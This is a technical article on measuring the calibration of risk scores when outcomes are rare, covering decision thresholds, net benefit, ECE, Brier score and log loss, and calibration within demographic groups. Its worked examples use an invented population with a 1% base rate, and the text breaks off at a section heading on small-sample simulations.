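# Calibration of predicted probabilities: measuring it when outcomes are rare, and what it shows about fairness between groups

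## Predicted probabilities, rare outcomes and decisions

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about twenty of them. The same idea applies to any predicted probability, such as the chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years or that a defendant will be arrested again after release. Doctors, banks and courts act on such probabilities. Many of the events they deal with are rare, which makes calibration hard to check. The predictions also cover people of different races, sexes and ages, and much of the debate about fair algorithms is about whether, in every group, the event happens to about 20% of the people given a 20% risk.

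A *probabilistic classifier* is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case and returns a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the case is positive, that is, that it has the outcome in question. Medical and legal writers usually call this number a risk score. Write S for the score, and let Y be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Perfect calibration then means

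P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s that occurs.

Calibration means that among all the cases with score s, a share s has the outcome. This condition applies to sets of cases, so one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't refute it, and any check needs a long run of forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a check from 1920, in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts look too low. But with only 15 cases, one fewer rainy day would have brought the share down to 47%, inside the bin. Modern summary figures, such as the expected calibration error (the average gap between prediction and frequency over such bins),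 have the same problem when bins contain few cases.

Calibration at each score concerns only averages. Patients with a score of 20% may include some whose other characteristics put their risk at 5% and others at 35%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call agreement between predicted and observed risk at each score "moderate" calibration. They reserve "strong" calibration for agreement at every combination of predictor values, which they consider practically unachievable.

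### Origins

The subject began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. He proposed the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, now known as the Brier score. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition that most later writers repeat. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which they assign a probability of 30% occur in the long run. He also proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated. Dawid thought this damaging to Bayesian theory, since a real forecaster ought to be able to consider that they might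 be badly calibrated.

Medical researchers came to the subject through treatment decisions. Pauker and Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of therapeutic decisions in 1975, and in 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way of judging a risk score by the decisions it leads to. Machine learning researchers took up calibration around 2000, when Platt fitted a logistic curve to the outputs of support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance rather than a probability. The question of fairness between groups arose most recently.

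### Base rates, ranking and calibration

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the outcome; medical papers call it prevalence or event fraction. *Class imbalance* means a base rate far from 50%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or neighbouring tumours. Of these women, 20% had a malignant tumour, which the paper calls moderate imbalance. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a poor guide when outcomes are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a rule that labels everybody negative is 99% accurate but finds no cases.

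*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. It does not refer to unfair treatment. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative one.

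Discrimination and calibration are independent. Suppose a clinic gives every one of those 3,369 women the same score, equal to the proportion who have a malignant tumour, about 20%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't rank the women by risk, so its AUC is 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give an example of good discrimination with poor calibration. They imagine dividing by 100 all the probabilities from ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC stays at 0.91, but the probabilities are now far too low, with none above 1%.

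### From costs to a decision threshold

Whether the second failure matters depends on what people do with the score. Suppose a decision-maker can either act (operate, refuse a payment, detain) or not, and let p be the true probability that the case is positive. Acting on a negative case is a false positive, with loss C_FP, and not acting on a positive case is a false negative, with loss C_FN. Both losses are measured relative to the right decision for the same case, which has zero loss.

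Acting goes wrong only if the case is negative, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Refraining goes wrong only if the case is positive, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives the *decision threshold* t:

act when p > t, where t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general version from four costs, one for each pairing of decision and outcome, and pointed out that only this ratio affects the decision.

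If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then t = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Among people whose risk is exactly 10%, ten interventions reach on average one person with the outcome and nine without, so the benefit to the one equals the combined harm to the nine. Using a threshold of 0.1 therefore means accepting up to nine false positives per true positive. For ADNEX, the choice is between advanced and conservative surgery, and 10% is the commonly recommended threshold. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations per necessary one, to 40%, which means accepting up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

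The threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. The formula then gives a threshold probability of fraud of about 15% for a $100 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment, so the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment even if it has a 95% chance of being legitimate. Because the threshold depends on the amount, the bank needs probabilities that are right over the whole range.

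A threshold of 0.5 is correct only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. They seldom are when the outcome is rare, because people usually try to predict a rare event when missing it would be serious. The correct threshold can also be above 0.5, for example 0.8 when a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative. But 0.5 is a common default, and few cases reach it when the outcome is rare, even if the score is well calibrated. In the data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, an ordinary logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 detected only 31% of the malignant tumours, while correctly clearing 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the base rate in the training data, detected about 70% of the malignant tumours but produced more false alarms.

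The base rate is not the right threshold in general either. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues insist that the threshold should depend on the costs of error in the decision being made, not on how rare the outcome is in the population. Machine-learning researchers often ignore these costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model. At two of the three, more than half the papers reported accuracy, which weighs both kinds of error equally.

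### Right order, wrong decision

The derivation above used the true probability p, but a decision-maker has only the score and uses it in place of p. In an extreme case, a model gives a score of 0.05 to everyone who will fall ill and 0.01 to everyone who will not. The ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1, but a doctor who treats at a threshold of 0.1 treats nobody, so everyone who will fall ill is a false negative. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give a milder example in which the predictions of a prostate cancer model are divided by ten. A man whose risk is 40% is told that it is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have had.

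Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test on two million patients of two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select 206. A researcher who compared only the AUCs would have missed this difference. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, medical machine-learning studies leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

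An error in a predicted probability does harm only when it puts the score on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a patient with a true risk of 0.3 gets the same treatment whether the score is 0.3 or 0.6. For rare outcomes, where thresholds are low, even a small absolute error can change the decision. With a threshold of 0.05, a score of 0.02 for a patient with a true risk of 0.06 is only four percentage points too low, but it reverses the decision.

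One could move the threshold instead of changing the scores. In the extreme case above, a threshold of 0.03 would separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. But finding that threshold takes data on outcomes, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that a new one is needed whenever the costs change. *Recalibration*, which means fitting a map from the scores to better probabilities, is done once and works for every threshold. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that when a particular measure of calibration error is small, no piecewise monotonic re-mapping of the scores would much improve on acting whenever the original score passes the threshold.

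### Net benefit

Counting the value of decisions requires a single scale for true and false positives. *Net benefit* uses the threshold itself as the exchange rate. For N people assessed, with TP true positives and FP false positives at threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds of the threshold. At t = 0.1 it equals 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. In the test of ADNEX that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues use as their example, 578 of 894 women scored above 10%. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. The net benefit is

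414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person, so using the model is worth as much as finding 44 malignant tumours per 100 women with no unnecessary advanced surgery. This figure has to be compared with the net benefit of other policies. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would catch all 434 malignant tumours but produce 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that policy, the model misses 20 malignant tumours and spares 296 women with benign ones. If avoiding nine false positives is worth one true positive, sparing those 296 women is worth about 33 true positives, which leaves a net gain of 13 true positives among the 894 women. Net benefit can never exceed the base rate, which is 49% in this sample. For an outcome with a base rate of 1%, the maximum is 0.01,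 so differences that look negligible may matter.

ADNEX was not well calibrated in this sample, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. It still did better than both default policies at every threshold between 5% and 40%, so a miscalibrated score can be worth using. However, the best cut-off was lower than the one the formula gives, as one would expect when predicted probabilities are too low. With a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 10%, but the cut-off with the least total harm was 6%.

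### Filling places by rank

Some decisions need no threshold because the number of places is fixed. A hospital may give its intensive care beds to the patients at highest risk, and a programme with fifty places may take the people with the fifty highest scores. Flores and colleagues distinguish such decisions from those in which each case is decided separately. If all the candidates come from one population and every place will be filled regardless, only the order of the scores matters, and dividing every score by ten would select the same fifty people. Calibration matters again if the organisers may leave a place empty because the next person's risk is too low to justify the intervention.

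Calibration also matters when a single list ranks people from groups in which the same score corresponds to different risks. Suppose that a score of 0.25 corresponds to a risk of 25% in group A, while a score of 0.30 corresponds to a risk of 15% in group B. Even if the score ranks the members of each group perfectly, the joint list puts the person from B above the person from A, who is at greater risk and may lose the place.

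A check on the whole population can miss this. Imagine equal numbers of men and women with a score of 0.30, and let 40% of the men and 20% of the women have the outcome. Overall, 30% have it, and the score looks perfectly calibrated. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure miscalibration within groups by exactly this kind of gap, the difference in outcome rates between people of different groups who share a score. *Calibration within groups* requires the gap to vanish and the score to be right in each group. With G for the group,

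P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

The condition does not require any minimum level of discrimination. A score that gives each person their group's base rate satisfies it, even though that score does not rank people within a group.

People treat calibration within each group as a matter of fairness because, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, scores should match the actual risk in each group. When they don't, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. If the decision-maker instead applies one threshold to everybody, there will be needless interventions in the group whose risk is overstated and missed cases in the group whose risk is understated.

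## Mathematical analysis: what each measure reports when positives are rare

A measure of calibration within groups should be large for a badly calibrated group and small for a well calibrated one, but many of the usual measures fail at this when the outcome is rare. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major measures and sorted them into five families. Point-based measures compare each prediction with its own outcome and average the results. Bin-based measures first pool cases with similar scores. Curve-based measures fit a smooth calibration curve, and cumulative measures add up the errors in order of the score. The fifth family is for software that locates objects in images. Lane concluded that no single measure is better than all the others, and that published comparisons cover only small subsets of them.

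### A population with a base rate of 1%

The examples for all the measures use the same invented population of 10,000 people. Of these, 9,500 have a true risk of 0.004 and 500 have a true risk of 0.124. Suppose the outcomes match the risks exactly, so that 38 of the low-risk people and 62 of the high-risk people are positive. That makes 100 positives, a base rate of 1%.

The *correct score* gives everybody their true risk. The *doubled score* also gives low-risk people their true risk, but it gives high-risk people 0.248, twice their true risk. For comparison, the *base-rate score* gives everybody 0.01, and the *zero score* gives everybody 0.

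Whether the doubling does harm depends on the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.2 nobody in this population should be selected, since even the high-risk people are well below it. The doubled score puts all 500 of them above it, which produces 62 true positives and 438 false positives. The net benefit is

62/10,000 − (438/10,000) × (0.2/0.8) = −0.0048,

compared with zero for selecting nobody. The loss is almost half of 0.01, the most that any score could gain at this base rate. At a threshold of 0.1 the doubling does no harm at all. The correct and the doubled score then select the same 500 people, with a net benefit of 0.0013.

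### Reliability diagrams and binned errors

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each score bin against the mean prediction. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Lane advises placing each point at the mean prediction instead of the centre of the bin, which matters a good deal when outcomes are rare. The lowest of ten equal-width bins runs from 0 to 0.1, so its centre is 0.05, over twelve times the risk of the 9,500 people in it.

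The diagram for the doubled score has one point on the diagonal, at 0.004, and one far below it, where the prediction is 0.248 and the frequency is 0.124. A reader would notice the error at the second point, but an error at the first, which represents 95% of the population, would be practically invisible. If the score gave these low-risk people 0.0004, a tenth of their true risk, the point would move by less than half a percent of the length of the axis.

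The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n_b cases in bin b, mean prediction s̄_b and observed frequency ȳ_b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.

Only the 500 high-risk people contribute to the doubled score's ECE, which is 0.05 × 0.124 = 0.0062. Most readers would take an average error of 0.6 percentage points as a sign of excellent calibration. The zero score, which is useless, has an ECE of 0.01, and the base-rate score has a perfect ECE of 0.

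ECE works poorly for rare outcomes partly because it measures absolute gaps, which shrink with the base rate. If a score predicts r times the true risk in every case, its ECE is |r − 1| times the base rate, as long as the bins keep the different risks apart. Doubling every risk therefore gives an ECE of 0.3 when the base rate is 30%, 0.01 when it is 1% and 0.001 when it is 0.1%. A score that never overestimates risk cannot have an ECE above the base rate, however badly it underestimates. In Lane's example, a predicted probability of 0.001 where the true frequency is 0.01 is a tenfold error, but the absolute gap is only 0.009. This also distorts comparisons between groups. If a score doubles everyone's risk, its ECE is five times as high in a group with a base rate of 5% as in a group with a base rate of 1%.

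ECE also weights each bin by its size. When the outcome is rare, nearly everyone is in the lowest bin, and the few people for whom a decision is in question are in the bins above it. In the example, those few are 5% of the total, so their calibration gap of 0.124 adds only 0.0062 to ECE.

Errors within the crowded bin can also cancel out. For example, a *reversed score* gives the 9,500 low-risk people 0.0105 and the 500 high-risk people 0.0005. It ranks the two groups in the wrong order and gives people with a risk of about one in eight a score of one in 2,000. With ten bins of equal width, all 10,000 people fall into the lowest bin. The mean prediction and the observed frequency there are both exactly 0.01, so the ECE is 0.

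*Equal-mass* bins, which contain equal numbers of cases, expose this error. The lowest thousand scores now belong to the 500 high-risk people and 500 of the others, with a mean prediction of 0.0055 and an observed frequency of 0.064. In the other nine bins the prediction is 0.0105 and the frequency 0.004. The ECE becomes

0.1 × 0.0585 + 0.9 × 0.0065 = 0.0117.

Lane reports that equal-mass bins also give less biased estimates, though the bins become wide where scores are sparse. They do not change the ECE of the doubled score, because the top bin mixes the 500 high-risk people with 500 low-risk ones, which halves the gap between predicted and observed rates but doubles the bin's weight.

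The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) drops the weights and takes the largest gap:

MCE = max_b |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.

The doubled score has an MCE of 0.124 with equal-width bins and 0.062 with equal-mass bins. An analyst would notice either figure. But a bin with a handful of cases can produce the largest gap by chance, and *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to be calibrated, leaves MCE out because sparse bins and rare events can dominate it. MCE is also an absolute gap, so the tenfold error at the bottom of the scale would barely affect it.

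Measures that don't use bins still have the problem of scale. The *integrated calibration index*, a curve-based measure, averages the distance between each prediction and a smooth curve through the outcomes. If the curve passes through the true risks, the index for the doubled score is again 0.0062. Two related measures, E50 and E90, are the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances. Both are 0 for the doubled score, because 95% of the people have the right prediction. A cumulative measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, sorts the people by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, and takes the total's greatest distance from zero, divided by N. It is 0.0062 for both the doubled and the reversed scores, so it detects the reversal without any choice of bins, but its value is still tiny.

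Changing the weights helps more. The *imbalanced calibration error* in Lane's review raises each bin's share of the cases to a power between 0 and 1, and the power falls as the classes become more unequal. At a base rate of 1%, the power is about 0.08, so the bins get nearly equal weight. The 500 high-risk people then get 44% of the weight, and the error of the doubled score is 0.055, nine times its ECE. But small bins, whose observed frequencies are the least certain, also have much more influence on the result.

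### The Brier score and log loss

For predictions s_i and outcomes y_i, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − y_i)².

Some papers add up the squared differences for both outcomes, positive and negative, which doubles the figure. The Brier score is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when, and only when, the predictions are the true probabilities. When several cases share each score, it splits into three parts:

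Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between each score and the frequency observed at that score, so zero is best. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the base rate, and it is larger for a score that separates high risks from low ones. *Uncertainty* is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate, and no score can change it. (If every case has a different score, as with most modern algorithms, the split is useless without bins, because each "frequency" is then a single 0 or 1.)

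In the example the uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The correct score has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.0007, so its Brier score is 0.0092. Doubling the score adds 0.05 × 0.124² = 0.0008 to the reliability term, which raises the Brier score to 0.0100. The base-rate score has a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is 0.0099, slightly better than that of the doubled score. The zero score has a Brier score of 0.0100. All four Brier scores lie between 0.0092 and 0.0100, and any one of them would look excellent on its own.

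*MIRROR* (2026) reports on a neural network that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, most of them present in fewer than 5% of images. Its average Brier score was 0.0453 and its ECE was 0.018. A constant prediction equal to each finding's base rate has an average Brier score of 0.0472, so the network improved on it by only 0.0019, or about 4%. The network never reported 11 of the 14 findings. *MIRROR* recommends either comparing such figures with those of the constant prediction or not offering them as evidence of quality.

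The *Brier skill score* makes that comparison. It is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to that of a naive prediction. When the naive prediction is the base-rate score, the skill score is 0.069 for the correct score and −0.009 for the doubled one. But the skill score, like the Brier score, depends on discrimination as well as calibration. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) therefore accepts either only as a relative measure of calibration. It also warns that predictions for rare events have so little effect on the score that naive systems may score better.

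Simulations in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) show that flawed predictions in one population can have a lower, and so better, Brier score than perfect predictions in another. The true risks came from models of osteoporosis and smoking in an American health survey, where 7% had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Hoessly added 0.1 to every osteoporosis prediction and left the smoking predictions perfect. The median Brier score was 0.064 for the biased osteoporosis predictions and 0.168 for the perfect smoking predictions. The same thing happened in two populations that both had a base rate of 50%. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 where the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, while perfect predictions scored 0.200 where the risks were closer to 50%. A lower Brier score for men than for women, or for one ethnic group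 than for another, may therefore only mean that the group's outcomes are rarer or easier to predict.

A low Brier score also does not show good calibration. When the risks were spread evenly, adding 0.1 to every prediction gave the same median Brier score, 0.176, as adding or subtracting 0.1 at random, although only the first change makes the predictions too high on average. A score can be useful even if its Brier score is close to ȳ(1 − ȳ), the value for the base-rate score. The correct score in the example has a Brier score that is 93% of that value, but no score could do better in this population, and the 5% of people it ranks highest include 62 of the 100 positives.

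The doubled score does harm at a threshold of 0.2 but barely changes the Brier score, because the Brier score averages over all possible thresholds. Suppose that at threshold t the loss is 2t for a false positive and 2(1 − t) for a false negative. A negative person with score s is a false positive at every threshold below s, so their average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is the integral of 2t from 0 to s, which is s². A positive person with score s is a false negative at every threshold above s, so their average loss is (1 − s)². These are the terms of the Brier score. Lane describes the Brier curve, which plots the loss at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. The correct and doubled scores lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.124 and 0.248, about an eighth of the range. Thresholds above 0.5, which few people would use for a rare and serious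 outcome, make up half the range.

*Log loss* uses logarithms in place of squares:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln s_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − s_i)].

Log loss is also an average over thresholds, but with a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.05 counts about five times as much as one of 0.5. As a result, the doubled score's log loss (0.0459) is well below the base-rate score's (0.0560), even though its Brier score is worse. Both rules are proper, so the correct score ranks first under each, but they can rank two flawed scores differently because they weight thresholds differently.

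| Measure | Correct score | Doubled score | Base-rate score | Zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0062 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Brier score | 0.0092 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss | 0.0435 | 0.0459 | 0.0560 | infinite |
| Net benefit, threshold 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit, threshold 0.2 | 0 | −0.0048 | 0 | 0 |

The zero score's log loss is infinite because it gives a probability of 0 to people who turn out positive. Many would welcome such a severe penalty in an example Hoessly repeats, where an event has a probability of 10%, one model gives it 0% and another gives it 25%. The expected Brier scores are 0.1000 and 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out gets the better Brier score. But when the penalty is this severe, a few cases can decide the result. If three of the low-risk positives in the running example had a score of one in a million instead of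 0.004, log loss would rise by 0.0025, slightly more than it does when the score gives 500 people twice their true risk. Lane points out that a wrongly recorded outcome can have the same effect.

### Intercept, slope and four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians often describe miscalibration with two numbers from a regression of the outcome on the score, both on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or *logit*, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The model is

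logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(S),

and perfect calibration means an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high or low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. To judge whether predictions are too high or too low overall, analysts usually fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept alone. A negative intercept then means that the predictions are too high on average. (Lane's review gives the sign the other way round, which is a slip: a positive intercept raises the predicted log-odds, so the original predictions must have been too low.)

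For the doubled score, the slope is 0.81 and the intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, is −0.57. Both figures show the fault clearly, and their size does not depend on the base rate the way ECE's does. The intercept means that every person's odds would have to fall by 43% to bring the expected number of positives down to the observed 100. If the regression estimates both numbers together, the intercept is −1.06 and no longer describes the average error, so a paper has to state which version it reports. The reversed score has a slope of −1.17. The base-rate score has no slope because it takes only one value.

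Intercept and slope belong to a ladder of four levels, of which the moderate and strong calibration described earlier are the upper two.

*Mean* calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate. The reversed score meets this requirement, but the doubled score does not, because its average prediction is 0.0162.

*Weak* calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. That rules out the reversed score, but the intercept and slope don't measure curvature. A score can be too high in the middle of its range and too low at both ends and still meet both requirements.

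The definition used so far is *moderate* calibration, and ECE is meant to measure departures from it. The base-rate score fully satisfies this definition.

The base-rate score fails strong calibration if any predictor distinguishes high-risk people from the rest. Calibration within groups lies between moderate and strong calibration because it accounts for one characteristic, such as sex, but not every combination of characteristics.

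### Errors counted only among the positives

In all the averages above, 9,900 negatives outweigh 100 positives. Calculating the error separately for positives and negatives would remove this imbalance, but the result would not be a calibration error, because calibration concerns how often the outcome occurs among people with a given score. Among positives, it occurs in 100% of cases at every score, so only a prediction of 1 could look right.

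In the example, the correct score was 0.004 for 38 of the 100 positives and 0.124 for the other 62, an average of 0.078. Since the outcome for every positive is 1, the score appears to be 0.92 too low on average, even though it is correct. For any calibrated score, this apparent error equals the Brier score divided by the base rate, here 0.0092/0.01, so it is large whenever the outcome is both rare and hard to predict.

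The best-known measure of this type is the *stratified Brier score*. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh proposed it after finding that models of imbalanced data underestimate the probability of the minority class even when overall calibration looks good. Like sensitivity and specificity, it treats the two classes separately, with one Brier score for the positives and another for the negatives. In the example, doubling the predicted risk of the 500 people improves the score for the positives from 0.853 to 0.728. The score for the negatives worsens from 0.0007 to 0.0027, which looks trivial beside the improvement.

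*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) raised the same objection. The Brier score over the minority class is zero if every prediction is 1, so overestimating probabilities lowers it. The paper compared its own method, which moves the decision threshold, with methods that rebalance the classes in the training data. The rebalancing methods had significantly lower Brier scores over the minority class and significantly higher ones over the majority class. One would expect this pattern from methods that simply raise all the probabilities.

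Weighted by the size of the two classes, the two parts add up to the ordinary Brier score. They can mislead when somebody reads the minority part alone or gives both parts equal weight. With equal weights, the prediction that scores best is 0.93 for people whose risk is 0.124, and 0.28 for people whose risk is 0.004. Those would be their risks in a population where half the people were positive. An analyst who chose models by this average would favor predictions that are miscalibrated for the actual population.

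Wallace and Dahabreh's worry may still be justified for particular models. One can test this by checking whether more people with high *scores* turn out positive than predicted. The average score of people with positive *outcomes* is low for every rare condition, so it cannot show whether the worry is justified.

This confusion affects a recent clinical study, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026), which examined models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients from health records and chest X-rays. The study reports ECE for each condition, along with a positive-class and a negative-class version. Its formal definition of these versions conditions on the *predicted* label, which would be a legitimate check because the score determines that label. Its estimate, however, groups patients by their *actual* label. Suppose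 a patient has a score of 0.08 for a rare condition, so the model predicts "absent" with a confidence of 0.92. If the patient has the condition, the positive-class estimate records a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.

For gastrointestinal haemorrhage, which 7.08% of the training patients had, the model that used only health records had an ECE of 0.58%, a positive-class error of 91.64% and a negative-class error of 6.89%. A calibrated score would produce roughly these figures, although Lechuga López and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that ordinary ECE conceals severe miscalibration. If hardly any patient scored above 0.5, the average score was about 8.4% for patients with a haemorrhage and 6.9% for those without one. Weighted by class size, these give an overall average of 7.0%, almost exactly the base rate, assuming that haemorrhage was as common among the test patients as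 among the training patients. The two class averages are only 1.5 percentage points apart, so the model could barely distinguish patients who had a haemorrhage from those who didn't.

The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the study's main finding, that letting a model pass its least certain cases to a doctor worked worse for conditions with a high positive-class error. These tend to be the rare conditions that the model ranks badly, so the correlation may be due more to rarity and poor discrimination than to calibration. When the researchers gave positive cases more weight in training, the positive-class error fell, but the ordinary ECE of their main model rose from 2.08% to 4.88%. That rise suggests that the probabilities had become less accurate, although the researchers describe the fall in positive-class error as better calibration of the under-represented class.

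### Measures that suit rare outcomes

The simplest remedy for shrinking gaps is to measure error as a proportion. The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of positives by the sum of the predictions. For the doubled score it is 100/162 = 0.62, far from the ideal of 1. The overall ratio tests only mean calibration, so the base-rate score and the reversed score both have a ratio of 1. Computing the ratio for each band of the score is much more informative. The doubled score has a ratio of 1 in the low band and 0.5 in the high band, which shows that the error is in the high band. Proportional multicalibration, a standard for correcting scores in many groups at once, also limits the error in proportion to the observed rate. Ratios need enough positives in every band, because a band with three expected positives can easily contain one or six.

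A calibration curve on the log-odds scale gives the same information for the whole range. The doubled score lies 0.85 from the diagonal at the upper point. A score of 0.0004 for people whose risk is 0.004 lies 2.3 from it, although this error was invisible on the ordinary diagram. Lane describes curves made of straight segments on this scale, and the calibration intercept and slope describe the special case of one segment. But the log-odds scale also magnifies differences between tiny probabilities that may not affect any decision. For example, if nobody would act on a risk below 0.05, it hardly matters whether a person's score is 0.0004 or 0.004.

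*Cost-weighted* measures account for the fact that underprediction often does more damage than overprediction. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* replaces the absolute gap in ECE with a cost, C_o per unit of overprediction and C_u per unit of underprediction. Its example is a cancer model tested on 100 patients in five bins. The model's predictions are too high in three bins, too low by 0.15 in a bin of ten patients, and correct in the fifth, which gives an ECE of 0.0675. With C_o = 1 and C_u = 5, the low bin contributes 0.075 instead of 0.015, and the total rises to 0.1275.

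This improves on ECE by taking account of direction, but the cost still grows in proportion to the absolute gap, whether or not the gap affects a decision. In the population of 10,000, the same 5:1 costs give the doubled score 0.0062 and the zero score 0.05, so the zero score looks eight times worse. But if a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 1/6. At that threshold the zero score selects nobody, which is right for everybody in this population, while the doubled score wrongly selects 500 people. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* separates the two problems and notes that the costs of wrong probabilities may differ from those of wrong classifications. However, someone who cares about a particular decision needs the costs of wrong classifications.

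Only errors that move people across the decision threshold do harm, so one option is to calculate ECE only for scores near the threshold. Lane lists a cruder version that excludes all scores below a fixed value such as 0.01. For the doubled score, this keeps only the 500 high-risk people and gives an error of 0.124. For the reversed score, it would exclude the high-risk people whose scores are much too low, so the low scores need a separate check.

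Net benefit gives a more direct answer. Take each bin in which the mean prediction and the observed frequency are on opposite sides of the threshold t, and add up

(n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − t| / (1 − t).

When all the cases in a bin fall on the same side of the threshold, the sum is the net benefit lost by acting on the score instead of the observed frequencies. For the doubled score, it is 0.05 × 0.076/0.8 = 0.0048 at a threshold of 0.2 and zero at 0.1, which matches the decisions worked out at the start. The sum measures only the harm from miscalibration. At a threshold of 0.1, it is also zero for the zero score, even though that score cannot identify the 500 people worth treating.

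The sum can be very different for two groups even when the pooled figures show no obvious problem. Suppose the 10,000 people with the doubled score are women, and 10,000 men with the same true risks have the correct score. With narrow bins, the ECE for all 20,000 people is 0.0031, half the ECE for the women alone. A threshold of 0.2 selects no men and 500 women, 438 of whom would not have had the outcome.

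## Simulations: how small samples create false gaps between groups

In the examples so far, outcomes matched the true risks exactly, so 62 of 500 people with a risk of 0.124 had the outcome. In a real sample the number could easily be 55 or 70, and the observed frequency would differ from the prediction even if the score was correct. Every binned calibration error includes such chance gaps. They are larger in small groups, so a score can look worse calibrated for a minority than for the majority even when it is equally well calibrated for both.

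### Why chance gaps do not cancel

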